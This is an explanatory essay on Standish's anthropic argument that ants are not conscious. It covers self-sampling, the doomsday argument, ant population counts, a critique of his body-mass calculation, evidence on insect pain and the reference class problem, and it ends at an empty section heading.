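# Why am I not an ant? Standish's anthropic argument and the reference class problem

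## The question, the sampling rule and a first count of ants

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer of a certain kind, or in a certain place or time. Cosmologists use it to consider why the universe they see can support life, and some philosophers have used it to estimate how long humanity will last. In the 2000s the Australian physicist and programmer Russell Standish applied it to the question of why he was not an ant.

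Ants outnumber people by more than two million to one. If ants are conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be an ant, then people are a tiny fraction of the conscious beings on Earth, and you were very unlikely to be human. If ants have no experience at all, you could never have found yourself being one, so their numbers don't make your being human unlikely. Being human therefore looks like evidence that ants are not conscious. Standish accepts that conclusion, but others think nobody could learn about insect minds this way, and they blame the sampling rule behind the argument.

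According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Standish studied physics and mathematics, wrote a doctorate on statistical mechanics, ran the high performance computing unit at the University of New South Wales and later held a visiting chair in mathematics there. He made the ant argument in section 5.4 of *Theory of Nothing* (2006), a book about what follows if everything exists and the reality we observe has to be compatible with our existing in it. He posted a separate paper, "Ants are not Conscious", in February 2008 and last revised it in February 2013. The *Open Journal of Philosophy* also published it, in volume 3, pages 1 to 4, according to *Publications of Russell Standish* and the PhilArchive entry for *Ants Are Not Conscious* (2013).

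### Reasoning as a random sample

Standish needs a rule called the Self-Sampling Assumption, or SSA. Under this rule, you reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the actual observers in a set called your reference class. In the ant argument, an observer is any conscious being. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the rule and defends it in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002).

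His simplest case is a dungeon with a hundred cells and one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners know this, but none can see the outside of their own cell. Most people say a prisoner should expect blue, with 90% confidence, and a prisoner who reasons as if randomly drawn from the hundred gets the same answer.

Betting supports this answer. If every prisoner bets on blue, ninety of them win, whereas if they all flip coins, about fifty win. Bostrom admits that this is not enough, because a list giving each prisoner by name the right colour to bet on would do better. But no prisoner could tell that list from the countless wrong ones, whereas they do know the proportion of blue cells. They also all have the same evidence, so they should presumably all have the same confidence in blue, and 90% is the only level at which a bookmaker cannot guarantee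 a profit from them as a group. Suppose they each think blue and red equally likely. The bookmaker then offers every prisoner a one-pound bet on red at even odds, which they regard as fair. Ninety lose a pound and ten win a pound, so the group loses eighty pounds.

The answer would still be 90% if there had been no lottery and the prisoners had been in their cells since birth, or since the beginning of the universe, as long as they knew nothing that hinted at their own colour. SSA is a rule about what to believe when you are ignorant. Standish's argument about ants therefore doesn't require souls to have been randomly assigned to bodies, though a natural first reaction is to object, correctly, that they weren't.

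A more serious difference is that the prisoner does not know the colour of the cell, whereas you have always known that you are not an ant. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher John Leslie that partly addresses this difference. Experimenters plan to rear two batches of humans, many centuries apart: three people of one sex and five thousand of the other. You learn that you are in the experiment. You know that you are female, but not which sex got the large batch. Leslie thinks you should be almost certain that it was the women, since if everybody in the experiment reasons like that, five thousand are right and three are wrong. He warns against replying, "My genes are female, so I have to observe myself to be female". Your sex is evidence about the make-up of the whole group even though you knew it all along.

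If that is right, a reference class can include people who differ in sex and live centuries apart, and Bostrom thinks similar stories would work for tall and short, rich and poor, fierce and meek. It is much harder to say whether the class can also include a different species with a brain smaller than a pinhead, and the dispute over who belongs in the class is about that question.

Sampling whole observers is also a bit crude, since one observer may live for an hour and another for ninety years. In a later chapter of the book, *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom introduces the observer-moment, a brief stretch of one observer's experience. The Strong Self-Sampling Assumption is SSA with this smaller unit, so you reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. Bostrom's example is a man with severe amnesia who is the only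 observer ever to exist. The man spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, and never remembers how long he has been anywhere. At any point he should assign a probability of 2/3 to being in Room 1, because two thirds of his observer-moments occur there. The answer is the same whether a moment lasts five seconds or five minutes, as long as all moments are the same length.

### The doomsday argument

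In the dungeon and in Leslie's two batches, the number of observers is fixed at a hundred prisoners or 5,003 people. Standish's argument must also handle a total that depends on the hypothesis, because there are many more observers if ants are conscious than if they are not. The best-known argument with this feature is the doomsday argument, which infers a smaller total number of humans from one's early place in the order of human births. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it first but did not publish it, and Leslie then defended it at length, notably in *The End of the World* (1996).

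Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* leads up to the doomsday argument with a second set of rooms, numbered 1 to 100. A fair coin toss determines whether one person comes into existence in every room (heads) or only in each of rooms 1 to 10 (tails). You wake up in one of the rooms, open the door and see the number 7. By SSA, the chance of being in room 7 was 1 in 100 on heads and 1 in 10 on tails. Your evidence is therefore 10 times as probable on tails as on heads, which is a likelihood ratio of 10. You started at even odds, so the odds are now 10 to 1 in favour of tails, a probability of about 91%.

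Now swap the room number for your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births. Take two hypotheses about the total number of humans who will ever live:

- Doom Early: 200 billion, because humanity dies out within about a century.
- Doom Late: 200 trillion, because humanity survives and settles the galaxy.

By SSA, the chance of having exactly your birth rank is 1 in 200 billion on Doom Early and 1 in 200 trillion on Doom Late, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of Doom Early. If you had given Doom Early a probability of 5% after thinking about risks such as wars and asteroids, your odds would have been 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 1,000 gives about 53 to 1, or a probability of 98%, even though you have learned nothing new about those risks.

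Nobody knows your exact rank, but it drops out of this calculation as long as both hypotheses allow it. Bostrom uses 60 billion. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* puts births so far at about 117 billion, while a simpler model in a Scientific American article of the same title gives a little over 93 billion. A round 100 billion is fair, and any of these figures leaves the ratio at 1,000. The totals still need some care. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Reasoning about doom* (2024) discusses another version of Bostrom's argument in which the smaller total is 100 billion, which humanity has already passed if the Bureau's figure is right. Schwarz, who teaches the argument, finds many other problems with its usual formulations.

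### Counting ants

The ant argument has the same structure as the numbered rooms example. There is a small group of observers under one hypothesis, and the other adds a huge number who are not in your position. You find yourself in the group that exists under both hypotheses. To quantify the argument, we need to know how many ants and how many people there are.

The current ant census comes from Patrick Schultheiss, Sabine Nooten and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*. They pooled 489 studies from every continent where ants live. For ants that forage on the ground, they used leaf-litter samples, which give the number of ants in a known area. They multiplied the average density in each biome by the biome's total area and got about 3 quadrillion ants in all (a quadrillion is a million billion). Adding estimates for ants in trees and ants that stay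 in the nest brought the total to 19.8 quadrillion, give or take 5 quadrillion.

They consider this conservative. They had no usable data for boreal forests or underground habitats, and they left out eggs, larvae and the reproductive castes. They are also unsure how representative their figure for nest-bound ants is. Still, their estimate is a better basis than the older ones of 1 to 10 quadrillion, which Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson got by assuming that ants are 1% of all insects. The number of insects was someone else's extrapolation from southeastern England to all the land on Earth.

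People are easier to count. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) has a projection of 8.2 billion for July 2026. Now compare two hypotheses, leaving every other animal aside for the moment:

- Humans only: humans are conscious and ants are not.
- Humans and ants: both are conscious.

On the first, every observer is human, so the probability that a randomly drawn observer is human is 1. On the second, it is the human share of the total:

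8.2 billion ÷ (8.2 billion + 19.8 quadrillion) ≈ 1 in 2.4 million

Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 million in favour of "humans only". In general, the ratio is 1 plus the number of ants per person. The figure of 2.5 million in press reports such as GBH's *The number of ants on Earth has a mass greater than all birds and mammals combined* (2022) comes from rounding the number of ants up to 20 quadrillion and dividing by the 2022 population, which was 7.99 billion according to FRED's *Population, Total for World*.

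The census error barely matters here. If the ant total is 5 quadrillion higher or lower, the ratio of ants to humans still falls between about 1.8 million and 3 million. Even the lowest older guess, 1 quadrillion ants, gives a ratio of more than 120,000.

A likelihood ratio is not yet a probability that ants lack experience. One has to combine it with a prior, which is how likely one thought ant consciousness was before bringing in the fact of being human. That prior should come from the ordinary evidence, such as how ants behave and what their nervous systems are like. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of 2.4 million gives the following:

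| Prior probability that ants are conscious | Probability after taking "I am human" into account |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00004% |
| 99% | 0.004% |
| 99.99% | 0.4% |
| 99.9999% | 29% |

The prior changes the conclusion only if it is extremely high. To still think after the calculation that ants are more likely conscious than not, you would have to start with odds better than 2.4 million to 1 that they are. I doubt any entomologist would claim to be that sure of anything about an ant's inner life. This factor of 2.4 million is also far larger than the factor of 1,000 in the doomsday example.

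The count above includes only creatures alive today, whereas SSA as stated covers all actual observers, past and future. Widening the count raises the ratio of ants to humans, because ants have existed for more than a hundred million years and people for perhaps 200,000. Counting whole lives raises it further, because ants live shorter lives. If, for illustration, an ant lives for one year and a person for seventy, about 170 million ant lives begin for every human life. Counting observer-moments removes the effect of lifespan, because a longer life contains more of them. A count of everyone alive now is in effect a count of present observer-moments.

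Bostrom suggests in *Observation Selection Theory* that it may be appropriate to divide observers into moments of equal subjective time. A creature with less experience per hour would then have fewer moments per hour, which could reduce the ratio of ant moments to human moments. But for ants and people to have the same total number of moments today, an hour of an ant's life would have to contain only about as much experience as 1.5 milliseconds of a person's.

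The result depends far more on another assumption, that conscious ants belong in the same reference class as you. If ants are conscious but belong outside that class, every member of it is human on both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1, and your being human is no evidence about whether ants are conscious.

In *Theory of Nothing*, Standish calls the head count "a rather dubious argument", and his paper relies instead on a calculation with body masses. He does not doubt self-sampling or the conclusion about ants, as Standish (2008), *Re: Ants are not conscious*, a message to an internet forum called the Everything List, shows. A correspondent named Jason had objected that human observer-moments exist whether or not ants have any, so the probability that he experiences his own is 1. He added a thought experiment much like Leslie's, in which the first group has 5,000 women and 5 men, and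 the second, two centuries later, has 5 women and 5,000 men. Jason thought a man who learns that he is in the first group should just accept that somebody had to be.

Standish answered that being in such an experiment would be rare enough to need explaining, and that "We cannot arbitrarily define the reference class". This reply addresses Jason's example more than his objection. It is also awkward for Standish, because Leslie's two batches are among the better reasons anyone has given for comparing oneself with observers of a different kind. He kept his position and added that a creature must be capable of self-awareness to be conscious, a requirement he derives from anthropic reasoning.

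## Standish's calculation, from nations to body mass

Standish distrusts the head count because a similar argument seems to lead to an absurd conclusion. He is Australian, and China has about fifty times as many people as Australia. If his being human rather than an ant is evidence that ants are not conscious, then his being Australian rather than Chinese ought to be evidence that Chinese people are not conscious. The 2013 version of *Ants Are Not Conscious* addresses this "Chinese paradox" before it discusses animals.

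### The Chinese paradox

Standish replies that one should ask how large a country a randomly chosen person should expect to live in, rather than "Why am I not Chinese?" There are many small countries and few large ones, and he assumes that the number of countries with population x falls off as 1/x. Each of those countries contains x people, so the number of people who live in countries of size x is proportional to x × 1/x, which is constant. A randomly chosen person is therefore as likely to live in a country of one size as another.

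This doesn't quite work. If a random person is equally likely to live in a country of any population up to China's 1.4 billion, the chance of living in one as small as Australia is only about 2%, because 27 million is about 2% of 1.4 billion. Standish later corrected the distribution to a lognormal, in which the logarithm of a country's population follows a bell curve. Weighting a lognormal by population gives another lognormal, shifted towards larger countries. The typical person therefore lives in a country much larger than the typical one, and the cancellation no longer occurs. Australia is on the small side under this distribution, but hundreds of millions of people live in smaller countries.

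A simpler answer needs no distribution of country sizes. When Standish was writing, about one person in five was Chinese. The probability that a random conscious human is not Chinese is therefore 0.8 if Chinese people are conscious and 1 if they are not. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so someone who gave a one in a billion chance that Chinese people are not conscious should now give it 1.25 in a billion. Having fifty Chinese people for every Australian does not affect this ratio, because billions of Indians, Americans, Nigerians and others are conscious on both hypotheses.

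A harder version of the paradox is the hypothesis that only Australians are conscious. For an Australian, the likelihood ratio in its favour is about 300, the world's population divided by Australia's. But other people have the same kind of brain as Australians and talk about their experiences in the same way, so the prior probability is far too low for a factor of 300 to make the hypothesis credible. Ants do not have our kind of brain and do not talk, so the same argument does not justify a low prior for the hypothesis that ants are not conscious.

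### From species to body mass

Standish draws a different lesson from the paradox, which is that one should ask about a size rather than membership of a group. "Ant", like "Chinese", is a category somebody picked because it is populous. It also isn't comparable with "human", since ants are a family of more than ten thousand species and humans are a single species. Body mass avoids both problems because every animal has one and there are no group boundaries to draw. Standish therefore asks how heavy a randomly chosen conscious animal should expect to be.

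To answer it he needs P(m), the distribution of individual animals by mass, which he gets from two findings in ecology:

- Damuth's law: a species whose members have mass m has a population density D proportional to m^(-3/4). Small animals live more densely than large ones.
- A result for grassland arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives): among animals of a given size, the number of species S is proportional to the square root of the number of individuals I.

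The number of individuals of a given size is the number of species times the density of each:

I = S × D ∝ I^(1/2) × m^(-3/4)

Dividing both sides by I^(1/2) gives I^(1/2) ∝ m^(-3/4), and squaring gives I ∝ m^(-3/2). So P(m) is proportional to m^(-3/2), and an animal a hundred times lighter is a thousand times as common.

Now let A be the hypothesis that all animals are conscious, down to some smallest mass m₀, and let B be the observation "my mass exceeds 10 kg". Adding up the distribution above 10 kg gives

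p(B|A) = √(m₀ / 10 kg)

If the range starts with nematodes, roundworms that weigh about a microgram, p(B|A) is about 10^-5. If it starts with the smallest ants, which weigh about a tenth of a milligram, p(B|A) is about 10^-4. If the hypothesis is only that all mammals are conscious, the smallest animal is a shrew of about 2 grams and p(B|A) is about 0.014.

Extending the square-root rule from grassland arthropods to all animals is a big leap. No grassland insect weighs anywhere near 10 kg, and nobody has shown that worms, fish and mammals follow the same rule. Damuth's law also describes how densely a species lives where it occurs, not how many members it has worldwide, and humans are far more numerous than it predicts for an animal of our size.

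If one animal in 10,000 weighed more than 10 kg, the ant census figure of 19.8 quadrillion ants would imply at least 2 trillion such animals, or about 240 for every person on Earth. The actual number is far lower. Cattle, sheep, goats and pigs together total about five billion.

The formula can also miss in the other direction. Ecologists often sort animals into size classes that each cover a doubling of mass. If the square-root rule holds for those classes, the density per gram falls as m^(-5/2), and p(B|A) for ants drops to 10^-12. That would mean only about 20,000 large animals on the planet for all its ants. The true figure is around one in a million, so Standish's 10^-4 is too high by a factor of about a hundred, and correcting his shaky derivation would strengthen his argument.

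### The square root and what is wrong with it

Standish turns p(B|A) into a confidence c that A is false, using the formula c = 1 − √p(B|A). This gives a confidence of 99.7% for nematodes and up, 99% for ants and up, and about 90% for mammals.

The starting point is Bayes' theorem:

p(A|B) = p(B|A) × p(A) / p(B)

Standish sets the prior p(A) to 1. This looks like the most generous choice, and he says a lower prior would only strengthen the case against A. To reject A with confidence c, the left-hand side, p(A|B), has to be 1 − c. The remaining term, p(B), is the probability of weighing more than 10 kg before one knows whether A is true. The square root appears if p(B) is also set to 1 − c, roughly on the grounds that something one has observed should not have been too improbable. Then 1 − c = p(B|A) / (1 − c), so (1 − c)² = p(B|A), and the formula follows.

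But p(B) is not free to take that value. It has to be the average of the probabilities of B under the two hypotheses, weighted by their priors:

p(B) = p(B|A) × p(A) + p(B|not A) × p(not A)

If p(A) is 1, the second term vanishes and p(B) equals p(B|A), so Bayes' theorem gives p(A|B) = 1. Somebody who is certain that all animals are conscious stays certain, whatever their body mass. So p(A) = 1 is the most generous choice, but it gives a confidence of zero that A is false, not 99%. Lowering the prior lowers the posterior from 1 by an amount that depends on the prior and on the alternative to A, and the formula includes neither.

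An easy repair is to give A a prior of 0.9, which still heavily favours the animals, and to use the alternative hypothesis that consciousness starts at 2.5 kg, about the weight of a small cat. Under the same mass distribution, half of all conscious animals would then weigh more than 10 kg, since √(2.5/10) = 0.5.

| Hypothesis A | p(B\|A) | Standish's confidence that A is false | Probability of A after the repair |
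|---|---|---|---|
| All animals from nematodes up are conscious | 0.00001 | 99.7% | 0.0002 |
| All animals from ants up are conscious | 0.0001 | 99% | 0.002 |
| All mammals are conscious | 0.014 | about 90% | 0.2 |

With these assumptions, the corrected calculation gives a higher probability against ant consciousness than Standish's own, 99.8% compared with 99%. It also gives a higher probability than his that all mammals are conscious, but that probability is still only 0.2. Most people who study animals would say that 0.9 was too low a prior for mammals, which share most of our brain anatomy. With a prior of 99.9%, the probability that all mammals are conscious rises to about 97%. The same prior for "all animals from ants up" gives about 17%.

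Even a sound rejection of A would not show that ants lack consciousness. A is the claim that all animals from ants up are conscious, so it is false if just one kind of animal in that range is not. Mosquitoes, for example, might have no experience while ants do. To conclude that ants are not conscious, one has to consider the hypotheses on which they are and ask how probable B is on each. B is very improbable on all of them because ants alone vastly outnumber large animals. The body-mass argument therefore can't reach a conclusion about ants without the head count it was supposed to replace.

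### What should set the prior

The ordinary evidence about ants has to set the prior, but there is no agreed theory of consciousness to say which facts matter.

Fischer (2025), in *The Case for Insect Consciousness*, describes three ways around this, taken from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. The first is to assess insects under all the main theories of consciousness. Under some versions of higher-order theory, where a mental state is conscious only if you are aware of being in it, probably only humans are conscious, whereas under integrated information theory nearly everything is. The second is to set theories aside and assume that similar behaviour has similar causes, although that might mean counting plants as conscious too. The third is to look for a cluster of abilities that people seem to have only when they are consciously aware of what they are learning, such as linking a light to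 a shock that comes a second later. Fischer, who used to argue against insect pain more often than for it, finds that none of these approaches rules insects out.

The most direct recent evidence on ants comes from Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*. They anaesthetised three groups of a hundred black garden ants. They cut off the foot of one middle leg in the first group, burned it with a soldering iron in the second, and only handled the ants in the third. Then they put the ants on a hot plate and raised the temperature in steps. Four days after the injury, the ants that had lost a foot sped up at 36 °C, while those that had only been handled sped up at 38 °C. In people, pain from a normally harmless stimulus after an injury is called allodynia.

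A simple reflex should not change much over four days, so a lasting shift of this kind is better evidence of something like pain than a flinch. But the results for the burned ants were mixed, perhaps because many could not walk properly, and nobody has yet tested whether painkillers remove the effect. Vorjans and colleagues call their results "far from conclusive".

Other insects show more signs of feeling. Fischer describes an experiment in which a Korean team gave fruit flies the human receptor for capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot. Ordinary flies readily ate food laced with capsaicin. The altered flies took a sip, ran off and rubbed their mouthparts, and at high enough doses they starved rather than eat it. For *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* (2026), Thomas White and colleagues at the University of Sydney applied a hot probe, an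 unheated probe or no probe to one antenna of each cricket. The crickets groomed the heated antenna more often and for longer, and whoever scored the grooming did not know which treatment a cricket had received. According to Macquarie University's *Bees ‘facial expressions’ may be a sign of their inner lives*, bumblebees keep extending their tongues into the air after a drop of sugar water has gone, and shake their heads and wipe their tongues after salty water.

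Researchers often score animals against eight criteria for pain. According to ScienceAlert, flies and cockroaches meet six, while bees, wasps and ants meet four. An insect can score lower simply because fewer people have run the tests on it.

Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) review neural evidence in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, including work on brain rhythms, attention, sleep and emotion-like states. Awake honeybees have activity synchronised across brain areas at about 18 cycles per second, which resembles a rhythm found in alert humans. Fruit fly brains respond to a flash of an unexpected colour, but unconscious people's brains also respond to simple surprises like this. In people, the signal that goes with awareness appears when a longer pattern breaks, and nobody has tested flies for it.

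After shocks they cannot escape, even headless cockroaches stop trying to get away, as a miserable animal might, so this behaviour alone can't be good evidence of misery. Chittka and colleagues still think the evidence as a whole makes insect experience increasingly probable, though not certain.

Sceptics can accept all of these findings. Their main reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, is that similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms, and that unconscious circuits control more of our own behaviour than we think. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that much of what we call a fear response, even in humans, comes from a defensive circuit separate from whatever produces conscious experience. If he is right, an insect could have such a circuit without feeling fear.

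Published opinions on insect consciousness differ. In a 2017 report, the funder Open Philanthropy judged insects "unlikely to be conscious" but admitted that its probabilities were more or less made up. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which *Phenomenal interface theory* discusses, describes consciousness in insects as a realistic possibility.

A prior for ants somewhere between 5% and 80% seems reasonable, and anything much more definite is hard to justify. The prior for Standish's A has to be lower, because A requires every animal of ant size or larger to be conscious, not just ants. So the 0.9 in the repaired calculation was generous. For A to come out more likely than not, the prior odds would have to be better than 5,000 to 1, compared with 2.4 million to 1 for ants on the head count.

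If each new study doubled the odds that ants are conscious, it would take about a dozen to offset a factor of 5,000 and a little over twenty to offset 2.4 million. But the studies would have to be independent, and they aren't, because LeDoux's doubt that this behaviour requires experience applies to all of them. Behavioural evidence can make ant consciousness plausible or even probable, but it is unlikely to make anyone 99.98% sure. So if the anthropic step is sound, the choice of prior hardly matters.

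### Ant nests

Standish concedes that a whole ant nest might be conscious, even though no single ant is. The idea is less odd than it sounds, because biologists sometimes describe an ant colony as a superorganism, in which each ant works like a cell in a body.

Standish's argument has much less force against nests, because there are far fewer nests than ants. Colonies range from a few dozen workers to millions. Suppose the average nest holds 10,000 ants. The world's 19.8 quadrillion ants would then form about 2 trillion nests, or 240 per person, and the likelihood ratio against conscious nests would be about 240 instead of 2.4 million. With a million ants per nest, there would be only two or three nests per person and the ratio would be between 3 and 4. Body mass gives a similar answer. If an ant weighs a milligram, a nest of 10,000 weighs 10 grams, which is more than a shrew.

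The weakness of an argument against conscious nests is no reason to think nests are conscious. The experiments on injured legs and hot plates tested individual ants, so they provide little evidence about whether a colony feels anything.

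## Who belongs in the reference class

The factor of 2.4 million against ant consciousness applies only if conscious ants would belong in your reference class. In *Ants Are Not Conscious*, Standish mentions three possible classes: all conscious beings, conscious beings capable of introspection, and beings able to understand anthropic arguments. He chooses the widest. A fourth proposal keeps every conscious being in the class but gives more weight to those with more experience. The choice makes an enormous difference:

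| Reference class | Likelihood ratio against ant consciousness, given that you are human |
|---|---|
| All conscious beings | 2.4 million |
| Beings capable of introspection | 1, unless conscious ants would also be introspective |
| Beings able to understand the argument | 1 |
| All conscious beings, weighted by amount of experience | Anywhere from 1 to 2.4 million |

### All conscious beings

The argument for the widest reference class, which includes every conscious being, is that all conscious beings have subjective experience, unlike stones. Consciousness is therefore a natural boundary for the class of things you might have found yourself to be.

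A long online debate in 2010 began from this class, with bats as the main example. The opening post retold a Buddhist parable in which insects are countless and people are few, so a soul reborn as a human should treasure the chance. Even without reincarnation, it is puzzling to find yourself human when other animals are so much more numerous. One solution is that you could never have been a bat because bats have no experience. The writer found this hard to accept because it implies a sharp break between our nervous system and every other animal's in how they produce experience. He also thought that "why am I not an animal?" was no sillier than "why am I not a person from the far future?", the question behind the doomsday argument.

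Cucu (2026), in *Did I Roll a One in a Billion to Be Human?*, came to the same argument by comparing births. For every human birth, he estimates, there are 20 births of farmed mammals, 600 of farmed birds, 10,000 of wild fish, 180,000 of wild shrimp and 10 billion of insects. Being human is like rolling a one on a billion-sided die, and he suspects that the die is loaded. His suspicion depends on which animals he includes, since apes, for example, are so few that being human is no evidence against their sentience.

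The reference class might extend beyond conscious beings. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, discusses another of Leslie's examples, in which three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand receive them in a later one. If you have an emerald and don't know the century, you should bet on the later one, at odds of 5,000 to 3. Burock replaces the people with green balls. If you are holding a ball that came from either a group of three or a group of five thousand, the odds that it came from the larger group are also 5,000 to 3. He concludes that nothing in the method is specific to observers, so anyone who restricts it to them needs a metaphysical reason.

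Standish could reply that you could not have found yourself to be a ball. The same reply answers an objection by Heath White, who pointed out that you could replace "conscious" with "embodied" in the argument and conclude that insects probably have no bodies. But the reply relies on the special treatment of consciousness that Burock says needs defending.

### Beings capable of introspection

Many people first object that only a reflective being, which an ant is not, could ask why it is not an ant. Everyone who asks is human, or perhaps an ape or a dolphin, and there are too few apes and dolphins to affect the odds much. On this view, being human is unsurprising no matter how many ants have experiences.

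If the class contains only introspective beings, the likelihood ratio is 1 as long as ants cannot introspect. Being human would still be strong evidence that ants cannot introspect, because 19.8 quadrillion introspective ants would far outnumber the humans in the class, though few people thought ants could introspect anyway.

The philosopher Pruss (2017), in *An argument that insects are not conscious*, considers a similar restriction, to intelligent observers. He feels that the insect argument must be bad, but worries that the restriction is ad hoc. He asks why, if we may leave out insects for lack of intelligence, we shouldn't also leave out everybody who isn't at our exact level, and he offers no answer. A commenter, IanS, objected that the argument seems to need someone who knows the difference between humans and insects but hasn't yet noticed which they are. Pruss replied tentatively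 that the order in which you update on evidence doesn't have to match the order in which you learned it.

Pointing out that few beings can ask the question also isn't enough, as a thought experiment from the 2010 debate shows. Someone tosses a coin and makes a thousand copies of you. On heads, one copy wakes in a green room and 999 wake in red rooms. On tails, 999 wake in green rooms and one wakes in a red room. If you wake in a green room, the odds are 999 to 1 that the coin landed tails.

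Now suppose that the experimenter first picks 999 copies at random and erases their ability to reason anthropically, leaving you as the only copy who can ask the question. The odds are still 999 to 1, because you would have a 99.9% chance of being in a green room on tails and a 0.1% chance on heads.

In this example, however, the erasure doesn't depend on the colour of the room, whereas the ability to ask about ants depends entirely on species. To match the ant case, the experimenter would have to erase the ability to reason in every red room and in no green room. Any copy that could still reason would then be in a green room whichever way the coin fell. Someone who counts only reasoners would learn nothing about the coin from seeing green, while someone who counts all copies would still favour tails by 999 to 1. We can't tell from the thought experiment which of them is right.

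Cucu resisted the "only humans can ask" reply because he was talking only about his own birth, in which he rolled the die and got a one. Ariel Simnegar answered that any lottery winner would say that. If a lottery sends letters only to its winners, everyone who reads one has won, so winning is no sign that somebody rigged the draw. Cucu agreed that hearing the argument from him should not persuade anyone else. He still felt that he had been in the draw and could have lost, for example by being born a chicken, but he called this "simply an intuition".

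Simnegar's reply is too quick, because something can be good evidence even if you could not have observed the alternative. In Leslie's well-known example, a prisoner faces a firing squad and every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have noticed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, since survival is much more likely if they did.

In the ant case, by contrast, humans exist and ask why they are human whether or not ants have experiences, so conscious ants don't make it any less likely that somebody is asking. They lower the probability that you are one of those people only if you should reason as though you might have been an ant. The argument therefore depends on the intuition that Cucu was left with.

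### Beings able to understand the argument

If the reference class is limited to those who can ask the question, one could narrow it further to those who understand anthropic reasoning. That would exclude ants, so you couldn't infer anything about them from the fact that you are human.

According to the 2010 post, however, the doomsday argument no longer predicts an early end for humanity if the class is this narrow, because its prediction would also hold if anthropic reasoning went out of fashion within a few decades. The class also leaves out almost everyone who has ever lived, and a student would join it on learning the argument. In a footnote to *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom raises but does not answer the question of whether people who spend an unusual amount of time on anthropic reasoning could take that as private evidence for a class of this kind.

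He does show that the class can't be as narrow as possible. Suppose there are three rooms with one person in each. On one theory, two people have black beards and one has a white beard. On the other, one has a black beard and two have white. You have a black beard, which should favour the first theory by 2 to 1. But if your class contains only people who cannot tell themselves apart from you, everyone in it has a black beard on both theories, so your beard doesn't favour either one.

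The same mistake would prevent cosmologists from learning from experiments, because in a big enough universe some deluded observer will see any given result, whatever the laws of physics are. To learn from a result, you need a class that includes observers who saw something else. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of his book, Bostrom still finds that a class only slightly wider than the narrowest is enough. People with beards of either colour can introspect and understand the ant argument, so his objection doesn't rule out either of the classes that exclude ants.

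Bostrom also thinks the right reference class may change from one observer-moment to the next. In his example, a machine tosses a coin in an otherwise empty world. On heads it creates one person with a black beard and one with a white beard. On tails it creates only the one with the black beard. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on. Once the lights are on, you see that your beard is black.

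If each hour counts as one observer-moment and all the moments belong to one class, one moment in four is like yours on heads and one in two on tails, which favours tails by 2 to 1. But Bostrom says you may put moments when the observer knows their beard is black in a separate class from those when they know it is white and those when they don't yet know. The observer then sees a black beard in every moment in your class, whichever way the coin fell, so the odds stay even.

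The person with the black beard exists under both outcomes, as humans do under both hypotheses about ants, while the person with the white beard exists under only one, as conscious ants do. If Bostrom is right, a person who knows that they are human may use a class with no ants in it, though he doesn't prove that they must. He suspects that the choice of class will always be partly subjective, like the choice of a prior, although arbitrary differences between observers should not count.

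Bostrom thinks some anthropic arguments are better than others, and that the most rigorous ones work for any reference class a reasonable person could choose. To be confident that we are not deluded observers of the kind that worries cosmologists, we need only a slightly inclusive class. The doomsday argument needs a class that includes distant descendants, who may have very different beliefs and perhaps brains built from different materials. Bostrom says nobody is obliged to accept such a class. Standish's argument needs a class that includes ants, so by Bostrom's standard it is even less rigorous than the doomsday argument.

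### A line between lobsters and people

All of these classes need a boundary. *Disproving The Self-Sampling Assumption Using Horrifying Human Lobster Combos* describes a case in which any boundary causes problems. A billion tiny changes turn a lobster into a human, and a creature enters your reference class at change 700 million. Explorers discover a billion trillion part-lobsters underground. Scientists are 99.9% sure that these creatures are exactly 700 million changes along, with a 0.1% chance that they are one change short.

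Under SSA, you should conclude that the scientists are wrong. Your chance of being human is about 1 in 120 billion if the creatures are in your reference class, and 1 if they are one change short of it. Even after allowing for the scientists' confidence, the odds are about 120 million to 1 that the creatures are one change short. But that change might be a single neuron, and reasoning alone can't establish how many neurons a creature has.

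This would be a serious problem for anyone who knew exactly where the boundary is, but nobody does. Suppose you think it is equally likely to be anywhere between 300 million and 900 million changes. One change more or less then hardly affects the chance that the creatures are in your class, so you can accept what the scientists say about their neurons. You can instead infer from being human that the boundary is probably above 700 million.

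If the boundary is where consciousness begins, we can reasonably be unsure where it lies, and this inference is just Standish's argument with part-lobsters in place of ants. If the boundary is a cutoff you chose, such as a certain level of intelligence, there is no fact to be unsure about, and the objection still works.

In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik doubts that there is a hidden fact about which things are conscious. He regards "conscious" as a label our brains put on some physical processes, with no sharp line in nature behind it. He thinks that requiring observers to be capable of anthropic reasoning doesn't help, because it is unclear what would count. Observers might have to be thinking about their existence right now, or planning the evening might be enough. It is also unclear whether a computer program that prints the value of one of its own variables would qualify.

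One reader of the lobster essay proposed a test in which you wake up in a sensory deprivation tank with no memories, knowing only that you exist. The reader thought they might then be a woman or an old man, but were confident they would not be a fish. The test would exclude ants too. But anyone who can wonder what they might be is already introspective, so the test assumes the narrower class.

### Weighting by amount of experience

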